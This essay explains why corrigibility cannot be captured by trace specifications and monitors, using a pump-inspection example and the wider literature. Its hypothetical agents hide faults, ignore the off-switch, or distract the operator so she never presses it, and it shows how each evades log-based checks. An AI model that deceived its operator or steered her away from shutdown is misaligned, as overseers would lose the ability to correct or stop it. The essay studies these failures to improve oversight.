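# Why corrigibility cannot be specified as a property of observable traces alone

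## Traces, specifications and corrigibility

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown and does not manipulate or deceive the people who may order them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the notion in the workshop paper *Corrigibility*, out of concern that an agent with almost any goal serves that goal better by staying switched on, and so by default has a reason to resist being switched off. To rule out such resistance, an engineer will try to specify the required behaviour in a precise language and check the system against it. In computer science, such a specification usually describes traces, which are records of single runs of a system.

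### Runs, events and traces

A run is one execution of a system, from its start until it stops, or without end if it never does. At each step certain facts hold. The agent is working, say, or the operator (the person entitled to press the off-switch) presses it. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes on checking systems while they run, treats the facts that hold at one step as an event and gives each observer a fixed list of facts that she can see. Whatever is not on her list drops out of her view. The trace of a run is the sequence of events as they appear in the record, so an internal fault that no sensor registers belongs to the run and leaves no mark on the trace. (Bollig also uses "trace" for the whole run, hidden facts included. The narrower sense is the one that matters to somebody who has to check a specification against a log.)

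Suppose a log can contain three entries, "working", "pressed" and "off". Here are three traces it might hold:

- Trace A: working, working, pressed, off, off, and "off" for ever after.
- Trace B: working, working, pressed, working, working, and "working" for ever after.
- Trace C: "working" for ever.

A trace property is a set of allowed traces. A system satisfies the property when every trace it can produce is in that set. If T is the system's set of traces and P is the property, the condition is T ⊆ P. Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013) point out in *A temporal logic of security* that one can therefore judge each trace without comparing it to others the system might have produced. A single forbidden trace is enough for the system to violate the property.

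Nobody lists an infinite set by hand. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, describes such sets with short formulas. "Linear" means that a formula concerns a single sequence of time points, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains. The operators needed here are "always" (written G), "eventually" (F) and "next" (X). With them, a first attempt at a shutdown requirement is "always, if pressed, then eventually off":

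G(pressed → F off)

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. "Eventually off" holds at a step if the agent is off then or at some later step. "If pressed, then eventually off" holds at a step if there is no press there or if "eventually off" holds there. "Always" requires this at every step. Trace A satisfies the formula, and trace B violates it at the third step. Trace C also satisfies it, because it contains no press. Replacing "eventually" with "next" gives the stricter formula G(pressed → X off), which requires the agent to be off exactly one step after the press. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) calls the "eventually" version the response pattern and describes it as very common.

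What the formula captures is obedience: the agent shuts down whenever the operator presses the switch, however the press came about.

### The policy behind the trace

A policy is the rule that determines what an agent does in every situation, including situations that never arise. A chess program's policy determines its move in every legal position. A trace is more like the score sheet of a single game, which covers only a few dozen of those positions.

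*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that learn tasks written in LTL, defines policies, trajectories and traces. A policy π assigns a probability π(s, a) to each action a in each state s. When the agent acts, it produces a trajectory of states and actions. A labelling function L keeps only the propositions in each state that formulas can mention, and the trace is the resulting sequence L(s₀)L(s₁)…. The trajectory passes through only some of the states that the policy covers, so the trace doesn't show what the policy would have done if the run had continued differently. The labels also omit some of what was true in the states the agent did visit.

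The same gap appears in training. Guo and colleagues rate a policy by Pr(π ⊨ φ), the probability that a trajectory it generates satisfies the formula φ. States that the policy never reaches don't affect this probability, so two policies that differ only in what they would do in such states get the same rating.

### What corrigibility demands

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they name four criteria as the minimum:

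1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive the programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least notifies the programmers.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself.

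A log can record both the press of the shutdown button and the agent stopping, and the formula above relates these two events. Repairs and notifications are events too, but the criterion requires a tendency to carry them out, and a run in which nothing breaks doesn't show whether the agent has that tendency. The programmers' ability to shut the agent down is even harder to observe in a log, because they have or lack that ability whether or not they ever try to use it.

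The ban on manipulation is a different kind of demand because it covers attempts, which can fail, and influence, which depends on how the programmers would have acted if the agent had behaved differently. A log of the messages an agent sent to its operator doesn't show how she would have reacted to a message it did not send.

That comparison is visible in the paper's own mathematics. Soares and colleagues study a model with three steps: the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. They then compare a default action a\* with a manipulative action a⁻ that satisfies two inequalities:

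v(a\*) > v(a⁻) and p(press; a\*) > p(press; a⁻)

Here v(a) is the value of action a under the agent's ordinary goal if no press occurs, and p(press; a) is the probability of a press after action a. An agent that chooses a⁻ gives up some value to make a press less likely. It can perform only one of the two actions, so one of the two probabilities is always for an action it did not take. The paper adds that the inequalities neither define manipulation nor cover all of it. An agent might satisfy them without manipulating anyone if it spent effort on making a new subagent corrigible and this reassured the programmers.

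They also prove that if the reward for shutting down is below a certain threshold, the agent prefers a⁻. The same agent still shuts down whenever it observes a press, so it is fully obedient, but it may deceive the programmers to keep them from pressing. This is a form of steering, which means influencing the operator through false reassurance, withheld information, distraction or threats so that she leaves the switch alone. The paper therefore treats the button itself as the easy part. Simple programs already stop when someone presses a button, and the problem arises with agents capable enough to consider talking people out of pressing it.

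Later authors have kept both parts of the idea. Nayebi (2026) defines corrigibility by the five demands that the 2015 paper places on an agent's utility function (the numerical measure of what it pursues), the first of which is shutdown on request. Carey and Everitt (2023) also give formal definitions in *Human Control*, and they summarize the requirement as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer.

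### Why people want a specification over traces

Engineers have good reasons to prefer traces to cruder evidence. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) describe two runs in which a language-model agent answers a question about a code base. In the first, the agent searches the files and reads them before it answers. In the second, it gives the same answer without retrieving anything. Both runs pass a check of the final answer, but only the first, which contains the evidence, passes a check of the trace.

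A trace specification can serve as a monitor, a program that reads the log as it grows and raises an alarm at a violation. A monitor doesn't need a model of the system's interior, which makes it attractive for systems that nobody fully understands. Elkoussy and Perez check each of an agent's proposed tool calls before it runs. Blocking a violating call with a warning, while letting the agent insist, improved compliance in five of the seven models tested and slightly reduced it in two strong models.

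However, a monitor can only check what the log records. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) considers rules such as "an irreversible action on an object requires a prior approval for that object", and applies temporal monitoring to recorded attacks from public benchmarks. Most of the recordings lacked approvals, timestamps and changes of state. Because of these gaps, the temporal rules produced only verdicts that a list of keywords would also have produced.

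The same formula can also be a training objective. Developers usually train agents on a numerical reward, but a suitable reward for a task like patrolling between points while avoiding obstacles is hard to write and easy to get subtly wrong. A formula is shorter and readable. *Jaxolotl* (2026) reports growing use of LTL for specifying tasks when one agent has to learn many of them. Elkoussy and Perez turned their formulas into a score, the weighted share of constraints that a trace satisfies, and trained a small language model on it. On held-out patterns, accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5. The compliance score made up only half of the reward, and the rest came from correct answers and closeness to a model trace, so these gains cannot be attributed to the formulas alone.

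Designers who cannot write the formula may be able to learn it. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) lists learning from examples of good, and sometimes bad, behaviour as the main alternative to writing a specification directly. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) allow for sensor faults and lost data in the examples by grouping each observed trace with slight variants of it. Their method looks for the smallest formula consistent with at least one trace in every group.

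If corrigibility had a formula of this kind, all of these tools would be available for it more or less off the shelf.

### Writing a property down and inferring that it holds

Whether a language can express a property is a separate question from whether anyone can infer from evidence that the property holds, though people often confuse the two. Two systems from Bollig's notes illustrate the difference. Both emit a steady signal, and a hidden error may occur in either. In the first system, the signal continues unchanged after the error. In the second, a warning permanently replaces the signal two steps after the error. Given a symbol for the error, LTL expresses "an error occurs at some point" with the same formula, F error, for both systems. But an observer who sees only signals and warnings can infer the error from the warning in the second system and can never infer it in the first.

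Even a complete log, if it is finite, cannot settle whether a system satisfies "always, if pressed, then eventually off" over an endless run. Any finite log can be continued with presses for ever and no "off", which violates the formula, or with "off" for ever, which satisfies it. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) gives this proof for requests and acknowledgements. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, make the same point about "every request is eventually followed by a grant", and contrast it with a version that sets a deadline of five time units. With that version, a monitor can report a violation as soon as a deadline passes without a grant, though it can never certify that all future requests will be granted in time. For agents whose runs do end, Elkoussy and Perez postpone the "eventually" checks until the end.

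A property can also be easy to check but impossible to express in LTL. Sogokon and colleagues give the example "it is always possible for the robot to reach D", where D is a location on a floor. LTL cannot express this because its formulas describe only where the robot does go, not where it could go. A person with a floor plan and a list of the robot's possible moves could check it in a minute.

If corrigibility were a trace property that is merely hard to infer, longer logs or a deadline might solve the problem. But if no set of allowed traces captures corrigibility, any specification over traces is wrong, however good the evidence that a system meets it.

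Can any set of allowed traces admit corrigible agents but exclude agents that obey the switch while steering the operator away from using it? If not, must corrigibility be a property of what an agent would do on branches that nobody observes? How far can experiments sample those branches?

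## Agents that leave the same trace

A small invented case is enough to produce two agents that a log cannot tell apart. An AI agent operates a pump, and part of its job is to inspect the pump and report on it. An operator reads the report and can switch the agent off. Each run has four steps:

1. The pump has a fault with probability 0.1. Only the agent can see whether it does.
2. The agent reports "fine" or "fault".
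3. The operator presses the off-switch if the report is "fault" and leaves it alone if the report is "fine".
4. The agent stops or keeps running.

The log records the observable events in the example: the report, whether the button is pressed, and whether the agent is running at the end. The fault is not one of them, because only the agent detects it.

### With and without a fault

The candid agent reports truthfully and stops when the operator presses the switch. The reassuring agent also stops when she presses, but it reports "fine" whatever it sees. They leave these traces:

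| | No fault (probability 0.9) | Fault (probability 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Candid agent | "fine", no press, running | "fault", press, off |
| Reassuring agent | "fine", no press, running | "fine", no press, running |

If the pump is sound, both agents report this truthfully and leave the same trace. If the pump has a fault, the candid agent reports it, so the operator uses the switch and the agent stops. The reassuring agent keeps operating the faulty pump and leaves the same trace it would have left if the pump were sound.

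Both agents obey the switch, even if a visitor leans on it by accident, so neither ever violates G(pressed → X off), the rule that the agent must be off one step after a press. But the reassuring agent never gives the operator a reason to press. When the candid agent reports "fine", her probability of a fault falls from 0.1 to zero, whereas the same report from the reassuring agent leaves it at 0.1.

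The operator might become suspicious in the long run. A candid agent gets through 30 inspections without reporting a fault with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent, so 30 "fine" reports in a row should worry anyone who knows how often such pumps break. But this inference depends on the fault rate and the number of runs, and no single trace shows anything wrong. An agent could also defeat it easily by ignoring the pump and reporting "fault" at random in one run out of ten. The operator would then stop it as often as she would stop the candid agent, and every trace would be as frequent as it is with the candid agent, although the reports would be useless for detecting faults.

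*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines two hypotheses about an agent as behaviourally equivalent under an evaluation if they give the same probability to everything the evaluator can observe. The policies may still differ in histories that the evaluation never reaches. By this definition, the agent with random reports is equivalent to the candid one as long as nobody records the faults. The reassuring agent is equivalent to the candid one only if every pump in the test is sound. If some pumps are faulty, the two agents produce traces with different frequencies, but every trace the reassuring agent can leave is still one the candid agent can leave, which is enough for the case against trace properties.

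### What the operator loses

The property missing here is diagnosability, a term from fault diagnosis. *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (Cassez, 2010) treats a fault as an event that does not appear in the trace. An observer who knows how the system works but sees only the trace must announce any fault within a fixed number of steps, without ever raising a false alarm. The system is diagnosable if some observer can do this. Such an observer exists exactly when, for some delay Δ, no run that has continued for Δ steps after a fault has the same trace as a run without a fault.

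Only one of Bollig's two systems with a hidden error is diagnosable, because it replaces its signal with a warning while the other's signal never changes. The pump with the candid agent is also diagnosable, with a delay of one step. With the reassuring agent, it isn't diagnosable for any delay, because the faulty and fault-free runs look alike for as long as they last. The pump and the log are the same in both cases, and only the agent's policy differs. With the reassuring agent, the operator can no longer learn about faults, though she has as much power over the switch as before.

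It would be comforting if an agent kept things from its operator only when it was working against her, but the theory is less tidy. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study an AI and a human who share the same payoff but see different parts of the situation. The AI can act at once, wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. In their File Deletion Game the human knows which of two versions of an operating system she has, and the AI knows which version some deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, with these payoffs for running the code:

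| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always waits for the human, she does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI instead runs the old-version code without asking and waits only when it has the new-version code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So even when the AI has exactly the same preferences as the human and she is perfectly rational, it does better by sometimes acting without asking her.

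The reassuring agent cannot use this excuse. Garber and colleagues also prove that if one party can communicate everything it has observed, the other can make the whole decision without loss. In the inspection example, the agent can do this with one word, because it has observed either a fault or no fault. An agent that shared the operator's payoff would lose nothing by telling her and waiting, so a policy of constant reassurance must have another cause, such as a different goal or a flaw in training. The reassuring agent's behavior is close to what Lang and colleagues found in earlier work, which Garber and colleagues cite. Training on feedback from people with a partial view can lead an AI to present work that looks good but has hidden flaws.

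### The agent that nobody asks to stop

The refusing agent reports as truthfully as the candid one, but it ignores the switch, so the two behave differently only when the operator presses it. If one run in ten has a fault, the difference shows up fairly soon, because the trace "fault", press, running violates the rule G(pressed → X off). But suppose the pump is new and never develops a fault while anyone is keeping a log. The refusing agent reports "fine" every time, and every trace matches the candid agent's. It satisfies the rule in every run because nobody presses the switch.

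Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, because the "if" part of the rule never comes true. The problem is familiar in model checking, where a program automatically checks whether a model of a system satisfies a formula. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the example of the rule that an acknowledgement follows every request, which is vacuously true of any system that never produces a request. The model checker reports success, and the engineer may conclude that the acknowledgements work.

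There is a standard test for this. Take a part of the formula that occurs only once and replace it with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy. If the system passes even the harder formula, that part contributed nothing to the original success. In the shutdown rule, the part to replace is "off":

G(pressed → X false)

"False" is not true at any step, so an endless trace satisfies this formula only if there is never a press. The refusing agent satisfies it on its new pump, so its good record there did not depend on "off".

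The same test works on a single recorded run. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives the example of a car that must keep its engine above 3,000 revolutions per minute for the first 30 time units if its speed passes 100 at some point in the first 40. A drive in which the car never goes that fast satisfies the requirement but does not test it. The paper gives an algorithm that checks whether the "if" part of each requirement came true in the recording and lists the requirements for which it did not. A monitor could likewise separate shutdown logs that passed after someone pressed the button from those that passed without a press.

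Such a mark would be useful. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that vacuity checks have become a standard step in commercial model checkers, but that nothing equivalent exists for the hand-written commands and test suites that usually determine whether an AI agent's work passes. However, the mark would only show that evidence is missing, and a candid agent on the same new pump would get it too.

Vacuity isn't always a bad sign, either. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues point out in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers don't regard every vacuity they detect as a problem, and that checking some definitions of vacuity takes a lot of computation, so a user may wait a long time for results she doesn't care about. Everybody may hope that an off-switch goes unpressed for years, so it would be odd to fail an agent because its pump never broke.

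The probabilistic version of the rule has the same gap. Carey and Everitt call a policy obedient "on distribution" if P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0, where H = 0 stands for a request to shut down and S = 0 for the agent having shut down. This means that a request and a failure to shut down never occur together, so the refusing agent satisfies the condition if the probability of a request is zero. They also define a stricter condition, which concerns what the agent does when someone intervenes to make the request, whether or not one would have occurred otherwise.

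### When the agent itself prevents the press

The reassuring agent also satisfies the shutdown rule vacuously. The operator presses only after "fault", and this agent never reports one, so none of its runs in the example contains a press and the rule's "if" part is never true. The refusing agent avoided a press because its pump happened not to fail, whereas the reassuring agent prevents presses through its own reports.

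*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes the same loophole in programs that a computer builds automatically from a specification. These specifications often have the form "if the environment meets the assumption, the system delivers the guarantee". The paper compares this to a football coach's promise to the club's owners that the team will win if none of his players gets injured. He can keep the promise by working hard to win, or by injuring one of his own players in the last few minutes.

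This takes little malice, as their formal example shows. The specification assumes that the environment keeps sending requests forever and never repeats a request before the system grants it. If that assumption holds, the system must guarantee that it grants each request at the next step. A system that never grants anything satisfies this specification. After the first request, the environment can only stay silent or repeat itself, and either one breaks the assumption, so the system no longer has to grant anything. If the assumption is instead "the operator presses the button" and the guarantee is "the agent stops", an agent can satisfy the shutdown rule by making sure the operator never presses the button.

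Bloem and colleagues discuss one repair, a stricter reading of "if … then" under which the system must fulfil its step-by-step duties for as long as the environment fulfils its own. This closes the loophole when grants are due at the next step, but not when they are due only "eventually", because a system that has granted nothing so far has not yet violated the requirement. The stricter reading doesn't help with the off-switch in either case, because an agent has no duty to shut down until somebody presses the switch.

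A more promising proposal in their survey is that a system should never prevent its environment from meeting the assumption. This would rule out the coach's trick, and probably the reassuring agent too. But whether a system has prevented something depends on what the environment could have done, and a trace contains only what the environment did.

### The agent that steers only when it has to

An engineer who worries about the reassuring agent can install a sensor and record the faults. The engineer can then detect the agent when the log contains "fault present" followed by the report "fine", and a rule against that sequence is a valid trace property.

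The conditional steerer is an agent designed to defeat this remedy. It reports truthfully and stops if the operator presses the switch, but it also watches her through a camera. If it sees that she is about to press it, it sets off an alarm at the other end of the building, for example, so that she goes to deal with that instead. Otherwise it does exactly what the candid agent would do.

To see its traces, it helps to make the operator a little less strict. She still presses only after "fault", but she no longer does so after every "fault", because some faults can wait until the weekend. With the sensor installed, and with no record of the distraction, the traces are these:

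| | No fault | Fault that can wait | Fault for which she moves to press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid agent | no fault, "fine", no press, running | fault present, "fault", no press, running | fault present, "fault", press, off |
| Conditional steerer | no fault, "fine", no press, running | fault present, "fault", no press, running | fault present, "fault", no press, running |

The two agents behave differently only when the operator moves to press the switch. Even then, the steerer leaves a trace that the candid agent also leaves whenever a fault can wait. A later reader would assume that the operator had considered the fault and decided to leave the switch alone. The stricter operator in the original example would never knowingly let a fault pass, so with her the trace would look odd, but only to a reader who knew her habits.

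More recording helps up to a point. If the log includes every alarm, the distraction leaves a mark on the branch where it happens. On the other two branches there is no distraction to record, however many sensors the engineer installs, because the agent does nothing unusual there. A run in which the operator never moves to press yields the same full record with either agent. (Whether a readiness to steer that the agent never uses should count against it is a separate question.)

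A surprise test of the switch would also miss the steerer. If a technician presses the switch remotely and without warning, the steerer stops just as the candid agent does, while the refusing agent fails immediately. The test can expose the steerer only if the steerer is able to anticipate the press.

Real systems might combine these faults. Carey and Everitt imagine a highly competent future chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It could shape the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop. If she asked anyway, it could open a new chat window and carry on. They regard threats, deception and withheld information as the main ways a powerful agent might manipulate people to avoid shutdown, and none of these involves disobeying a request.

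### Four agents and three questions

The refusing agent, the reassuring agent and the conditional steerer each meet only two of the three requirements that the candid agent meets. This is a reason to keep the requirements separate when designing an agent. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does this by replacing the usual single reward with five components, ranked so that the agent cannot trade a higher one for a lower one. The top three are deference, preserving access to the switch, and truthfulness, and the other two are low impact and the task itself.

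The table below covers the same three requirements. Its entries describe the agents' policies, so they include what would happen on branches that a given run never reaches.

| Agent | Does it stop if she presses? | Does the operator learn of faults? | Can she press when she wants to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reassuring agent | Yes | No | Yes, but its reports never give her a reason to |
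| Refusing agent | No | Yes | Yes, but without effect |
| Conditional steerer | Yes | Yes | No, it distracts her first |

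## The argument, premise by premise

The inspection example supports a short argument with three premises:

1. A trace specification gives equal traces equal verdicts.
2. The candid agent and the reassuring agent can leave equal traces.
3. The candid agent is corrigible and the reassuring agent is not.

Suppose the pump is sound. Both agents then leave the same trace: "fine", no press, running. A specification that allows this trace passes the reassuring agent on this run, and one that forbids it fails the candid agent, so no trace specification can give both agents the right verdict.

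### Equal traces, equal verdicts

The first premise follows from the definition. A trace property is a set of traces, and whether a trace belongs to it doesn't depend on which agent produced the trace. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a typical example from computer security: the system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A run breaks this rule exactly when its trace contains a file read followed by a network write, so the run can be checked without looking at any other.

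Their example of response times shows what it would take to reject the premise. A service contract might require a mean response time below one second in each run, or only over all runs. Suppose a server handles ten requests, each in its own run, and takes half a second for nine of them and three seconds for the tenth. The mean over all runs is 0.75 seconds, so the server meets the second contract, although the slow run breaks the first. If the other nine requests had taken a full second each, the overall mean would be 1.2 seconds and the server would break the second contract too. The three-second run is the same in both cases, but under the second contract its acceptability depends on the other runs.

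The second contract is therefore a hyperproperty, which is a set of allowed trace sets, rather than a trace property. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) counts requirements about information flow, knowledge and robustness among those that need such comparisons between runs. Somebody who rejects the first premise has switched from trace specifications to a different kind of specification.

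### How two agents come to leave the same trace

Two agents can leave the same trace because the run never reaches a situation in which they would act differently, as happens whenever the pump is sound. Even a perfect record of the pump, the room and the operator would then be the same for both, and only a record of the agents' internal workings might differ.

Traces can also coincide because the record leaves something out. When the reassuring agent inspects a faulty pump, the run differs from one with a sound pump, but the log is the same. Koleini and colleagues call a property of runs opaque to an observer if every run has a counterpart that looks the same to the observer, and exactly one of the two has the property. With the reassuring agent, "the pump has a fault" is opaque to the operator, since each faulty run looks like a sound one and each sound run looks like a faulty one. With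 the candid agent it isn't opaque, because the report reveals the fault.

A better sensor can fill such a gap, but the second premise requires only one run in which the traces coincide, and they coincide in every run with a sound pump.

### Whether the reassuring agent is corrigible

Someone could consistently reject the third premise by equating corrigibility with obedience. On this view, the reassuring agent is corrigible because it stops whenever the operator presses the button, and G(pressed → X off) is a complete specification. But this definition omits the ban on manipulation and deception that Soares and colleagues included among their minimum criteria for corrigibility.

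The ban doesn't depend on a particularly demanding notion of corrigibility. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, a post on an AI safety research forum, Steven Byrnes (2021) explicitly uses the word in its narrow sense. His corrigible AI doesn't resist shutdown and keeps its shutdown switch working, much as Soares and colleagues require, but it also doesn't press the switch itself or try to persuade anyone to press it. An agent that hides every fault from the one person who would act on it would not easily fit this description.

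A better objection is that the reassuring agent, though a bad agent, did nothing wrong on the day when the pump was sound, because its report of "fine" was true. On this view, we could allow that trace and fail the agent for what it does on other days.

A trace specification judges an agent by all the traces it can produce, so an agent can share one trace with the candid agent and still fail because of another. The refusing agent, for example, fails when a pump breaks and it ignores the switch. The argument about a single run therefore shows that no trace specification can distinguish the agents using that run alone, but it doesn't yet show that none can distinguish them using all the traces they can produce.

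### The proof for whole systems

Let a be the trace ("fine", no press, running) and let b be the trace ("fault", press, off). The candid agent's trace set is C = {a, b}. The reassuring agent produces a whether or not the pump has a fault, so its trace set is R = {a}, and R ⊆ C.

If the candid agent satisfies a trace property P, then C ⊆ P by the definition of satisfaction. Since R ⊆ C, we also have R ⊆ P, so the reassuring agent satisfies P too. Therefore, no trace property is satisfied by the candid agent but not by the reassuring one.

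The proof makes no use of LTL, so a richer language doesn't help as long as its formulas describe single traces. The example is small enough to confirm this by counting. The log has three entries with two possible values each, which makes eight conceivable traces and 2⁸ = 256 trace properties:

- 64 contain both a and b, so both agents pass.
- 64 contain a but not b, so only the reassuring agent passes.
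- 128 do not contain a, so both agents fail.

A trace specification can thus distinguish the two agents, but only by accepting the wrong one. For example, the reassuring agent satisfies the specification "The operator never presses", but the candid agent violates it as soon as a pump breaks.

The result also holds in messier versions of the example. If a visitor sometimes leans on the switch by accident, both agents gain the trace "fine", press, off, and the candid agent's trace set still contains the other's. If the operator lets some faults wait until the weekend, the conditional steerer's trace set is also a subset of the candid agent's, missing only the trace in which she presses and the agent stops.

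An agent that always reports "fault", and so always gets itself switched off, has the trace set {b}, which is also a subset of C. Byrnes's definition excludes this agent because it persuades the operator to press, but no trace specification can exclude it while admitting the candid agent.

Clarkson and Schneider state the general principle in terms of refinement, a standard way of developing programs. The programmer starts from a specification and replaces it, step by step, with more concrete versions until a computer can run the result. She checks that each new version permits only behaviour that the previous one permitted, so refinement never invalidates a trace property. This is normally convenient, because she can prove the property once and then narrow the design as she likes. But the reassuring agent is a refinement of the candid agent. If an engineer proves every trace property she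 cares about for a candid design, and later narrows it to an agent that only ever reports "fine", all her proofs still hold.

Security engineers know another form of this problem. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, where the specification leaves the choice among the three open. The system satisfies the policy that its possible outputs do not depend on the secret, but a refinement that always outputs the secret bit violates it. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* looks for notions of refinement that cannot turn a secure system into an insecure one. In the secret-bit example, narrowing the system makes its output depend on a secret that should not influence it, whereas in the inspection example the operator needs the report to depend on the fault, and narrowing removes that dependence.

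This suggests a test for any proposed requirement. Clarkson and Schneider show that a system satisfies a trace property P exactly when every one of its traces belongs to P. If removing traces from an acceptable system can make it unacceptable, then the requirement is not a trace property. Corrigibility fails this test if we accept that the candid agent is corrigible and the reassuring agent isn't.

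The proof depends on reading "satisfies" as "every possible trace is allowed". Suppose somebody repairs the pump after every fault and the inspections go on for ever. The candid agent will then eventually report a fault with probability 1, and the reassuring agent never will, so the requirement "with probability 1, the agent eventually reports a fault" distinguishes the two. This doesn't contradict the proof, because an endless series of "fine" reports is still a possible trace of the candid agent, although its probability is zero. But the requirement concerns how likely the traces are, and an agent that ignores the pump and reports "fault" at random also meets it.

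### The price of a cautious specification

If no specification can admit the candid agent and exclude the reassuring one, an engineer might settle for a specification that admits only corrigible agents, even if it excludes some of them.

In security, it is often reasonable to exclude some harmless programs in order to rule out a harmful behavior. A rule against writing to the network after reading a file excludes a harmless backup tool, which has to do exactly that, but no program that obeys the rule can read a file and then send its contents away. Whether the same trade-off is reasonable for the off-switch depends on what a similar rule would exclude.

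The following derivation does not come from the literature. It rests on four assumptions:

- The log has only its three original entries and contains nothing about the fault.
- The operator sees only the report and answers each report in a fixed way.
- The agent is able to send any report, whatever the facts.
- An agent is not corrigible if it ignores a press. Nor is it corrigible if it keeps running while sending the same report with or without a fault, when news of the fault would have made the operator press.

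Suppose the specification allows a trace in which the agent sends a report r and is still running at the end. We can then build an agent that sends r in every run, whatever it observes, and keeps running whatever the operator does. The operator's answer depends only on r, so it is the same every time. Every run of the new agent therefore produces the allowed trace, and the agent passes.

The new agent isn't corrigible. If r makes the operator press the switch, the agent ignores her. If r makes her leave the switch alone, she will never hear of a fault, so the new agent differs from the reassuring agent only in its wording. A specification that admits only corrigible agents must therefore exclude every trace in which the agent is still running at the end.

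This leaves only traces that end in shutdown. An agent that satisfies such a specification stops in every run, including the nine in ten in which nothing is wrong with the pump, so the engineer gains nothing by using it.

Under Byrnes's definition, a specification can allow even fewer traces. If it allows the trace ("fault", press, off), it also admits an agent that always reports "fault" to get the operator to press the switch. If it allows ("fine", no press, off), it admits an agent that shuts itself down without being asked, which is very close to pressing its own switch.

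The argument depends least on the assumption that the operator has fixed habits. Suppose she sometimes presses after "fine" on a whim that has nothing to do with the state of the pump. An agent that always reports "fine" can then leave more than one trace, and a specification might allow one and forbid another. But if an agent passes and sometimes runs on after reporting "fine", the specification must allow all its traces with that report. A second agent that always reports "fine", and afterwards does exactly what the first would do, leaves only those traces, so it passes too. The specification therefore still can't admit any agent that ever runs on after "fine" without admitting one that always reports "fine".

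The assumption that she sees only the report matters much more. If she occasionally walks over to the pump and presses the switch when she finds a fault, the reassuring agent can produce a new trace, "fine", press, off. The candid agent never produces this trace unless someone presses the switch by accident. The rule "no press after 'fine'" now admits the candid agent and excludes the reassuring one, because her press adds information about the fault to the log. If she checks one pump in a hundred, and one in ten is faulty, this trace appears only once in a thousand runs on average. An accidental press after a "fine" report would also make the candid agent fail the rule.

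Dropping the assumption that the agent can send any report has a similar effect. Suppose "fine" counts only if it comes with a signed reading from a pressure gauge that the agent can't forge, and that a faulty pump never produces such a reading. The agent can then make a valid report of "fine" only when it is true, so the engineer can safely let the agent keep running after one. Both remedies put a fact about the pump into the record, and a fault sensor does this more directly.

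### Recording the fault

Lengthening the list of possible log entries does not help by itself. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) describes such an extension, made for technical reasons, in which each old trace is replaced by a family of new ones, with the added entries filled in every possible way. If an engineer adds a "fault" column to the pump's log in this way, with no sensor behind it, the trace "fine", no press, running becomes two traces, one with a fault and one without. This happens for both agents, so the extra column doesn't distinguish them.

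A sensor fills the column with the truth. The candid agent's traces are now:

- no fault, "fine", no press, running
- fault, "fault", press, off

The reassuring agent produces the first of these traces when the pump is sound, but when the pump is faulty it produces the trace (fault, "fine", no press, running). The candid agent never produces that trace, so the reassuring agent's trace set is no longer a subset of the candid agent's, and the proof no longer applies.

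A simple rule now separates the two: "always, if fault, then pressed". The press comes a little after the fault, so in LTL the rule needs an "eventually":

G(fault → F pressed)

(The sensor logs the fault once, at the start of the inspection.) The candid agent satisfies this rule. The reassuring agent violates it, and so does the agent that ignores the pump and reports faults at random, because it will sooner or later report "fine" on a faulty pump. The cautious engineer can again allow the agent to keep the pump running when the sensor shows no fault. The reassuring agent no longer passes under that allowance, because it passed before only when the log did not record the fault.

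The rule is meant to judge the agent, but whether it holds depends partly on the operator. If she decides that a small leak can wait until Monday, the candid agent violates the rule through no fault of its own. The conditional steerer would satisfy a rule that required only reporting every fault, because it reports every fault and distracts the operator afterwards. The table gives the verdicts on the agents as whole systems, with the sensor installed and the distraction unrecorded.

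| Agent | "If fault, then reported" | "If fault, then pressed", when she presses after every report of a fault | "If fault, then pressed", when she lets some faults wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid agent | Satisfies | Satisfies | Violates |
| Reassuring agent | Violates | Violates | Violates |
| Conditional steerer | Satisfies | Violates | Violates |

If the operator presses after every report of a fault, the rule about presses classifies all three agents correctly. But it identifies the conditional steerer only in runs where the pump has a fault and the operator moves to press. When the pump is sound, the steerer and the candid agent still leave identical traces, so the one-trace argument applies to them unchanged.

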